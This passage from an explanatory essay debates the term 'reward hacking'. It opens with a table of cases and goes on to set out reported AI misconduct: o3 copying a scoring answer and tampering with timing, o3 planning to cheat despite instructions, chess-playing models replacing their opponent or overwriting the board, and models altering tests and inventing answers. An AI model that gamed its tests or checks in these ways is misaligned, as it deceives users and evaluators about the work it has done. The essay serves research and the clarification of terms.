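| Ofria's organisms | Yes, if passing the test is the score | Gaming | Misspecified reward |
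| Evolved radio | Yes, as an oscillator | Gaming | Misspecified reward |
| Circling boat | Yes | Gaming | Misspecified reward |
| Box surfing | No | Neither | Neither |
| Q\*bert's blinking cubes | Yes | Gaming, perhaps tampering | Misspecified reward |
| o3's graphics-processor program, 2025 | Yes | Both | Task gaming, perhaps learned from a misspecified reward |
| Invented answer to an empty file, 2026 | Yes | Gaming | Task gaming, perhaps learned from a misspecified reward |

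The o3 program copied an answer that the scoring code had left accessible, which is gaming. It also interfered with the timing, which is tampering with the input.

### The argument over the word

The pattern hardly changes from the old cases to the new ones, which is the best reason to keep one name for them all. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post, defines reward hacking as doing well on the proxy by which people literally evaluate a task but badly on the goal they have for it. That definition fits Sims's towers and o3's program equally well. The post also describes an experiment by the research group Palisade, in which language models told to beat a strong chess program sometimes replaced their opponent with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. Like the student's network in the 1997 five-in-a-row tournament, these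 models won without playing better.

Suppose a model passes a researcher's coding task by altering its tests. Under a narrower definition that covered only training, the researcher could not say whether this was reward hacking until somebody had decided whether to train on the result, even though the model's behaviour would be the same either way.

One complaint about the word "hacking" is that it suggests intent. To most people, it means getting into a system against its owner's wishes, which a falling tower does not do. METR makes the related point that the boat could not have known it was reward hacking, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant the game to be played.

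Defenders of the term can reply that programmers' older sense of "hacking" implies no malice, and that Amodei and colleagues chose an example in which the agent has no notion of a bug. This answers the charge against their 2016 paper, but newspaper readers are unlikely to know the older sense.

The suggestion of intent may be apt for recent models. When METR showed o3 its own plan for cheating on the graphics-processor task and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times. On the task of speeding up a language model's training, telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way, though people could cheat more simply by starting their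 clock late.

A model's later answers are weak evidence of what it intended at the time. On some other tasks o3 reliably judged that its actions had been in line with the user's wishes, and METR acknowledges that models may treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. But unlike the boat, o3 could at least describe how its actions differed from what the user wanted. When one word covers both cases, readers can't tell which kind of program is meant.

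The other complaint is that the word covers both a designer's mistake and a program's act. Byrnes, in *steve2152's Shortform*, defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want. He agrees that o3's lying and cheating is bad, but says he is confused about why everyone calls it reward hacking. On his definition, the term describes a mismatch between what a designer wanted and what training rewarded. A model that cheats a user after training may earn no reward for it.

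Treating a flawed test and the program's response to it as one fault did little harm in the old cases. GenProg had no information about the sorting task except the tests, so the gap in the tests led to the empty list, and repairing the tests fixed both. With o3 there may be two separate faults. METR's scoring code left the answer where o3 could find it, and o3 interpreted the request correctly but did something else.

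The remedies also differ. METR recommends that developers who catch a model cheating in training patch the scoring function rather than simply punish the model, since punishment may teach it to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Sims, Feldt and Krcah all patched the score or the simulator. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that patching can't be enough if some cheating arises without a flawed reward, and suggests also training models to be more willing to admit failure.

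Defenders of the single name can point out that the two faults often occur together. Developers have reported models that altered tests during training and earned reward for it, which is both task gaming and exploitation of a misspecified reward. The Hugging Face break-in also combined two senses of hacking, since the agents seem to have been interested mainly in the test's scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

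Nobody has proposed a replacement term that fits every case. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes keeping "reward hacking" for flawed rewards in training and using "task gaming" for the rest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues mostly use "reward hacking" for training and "specification gaming" for what models do afterwards. But "specification gaming" is a poor fit when a user writes "do not cheat" and the model cheats, because the model has violated the specification as the user wrote it. The scoring code could be considered the real specification, which the model did satisfy, but many everyday requests have no scoring code.

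The narrow meaning of "reward hacking" is enough for the cases before language models. Whenever one of those programs reached a high score without doing the task, someone had been searching for that score, so the term correctly implies a gap between the score and the goal. When people use the term for a language model's behaviour, it leaves open whether there was such a gap in the model's training, so a writer who knows has to say whether there was.
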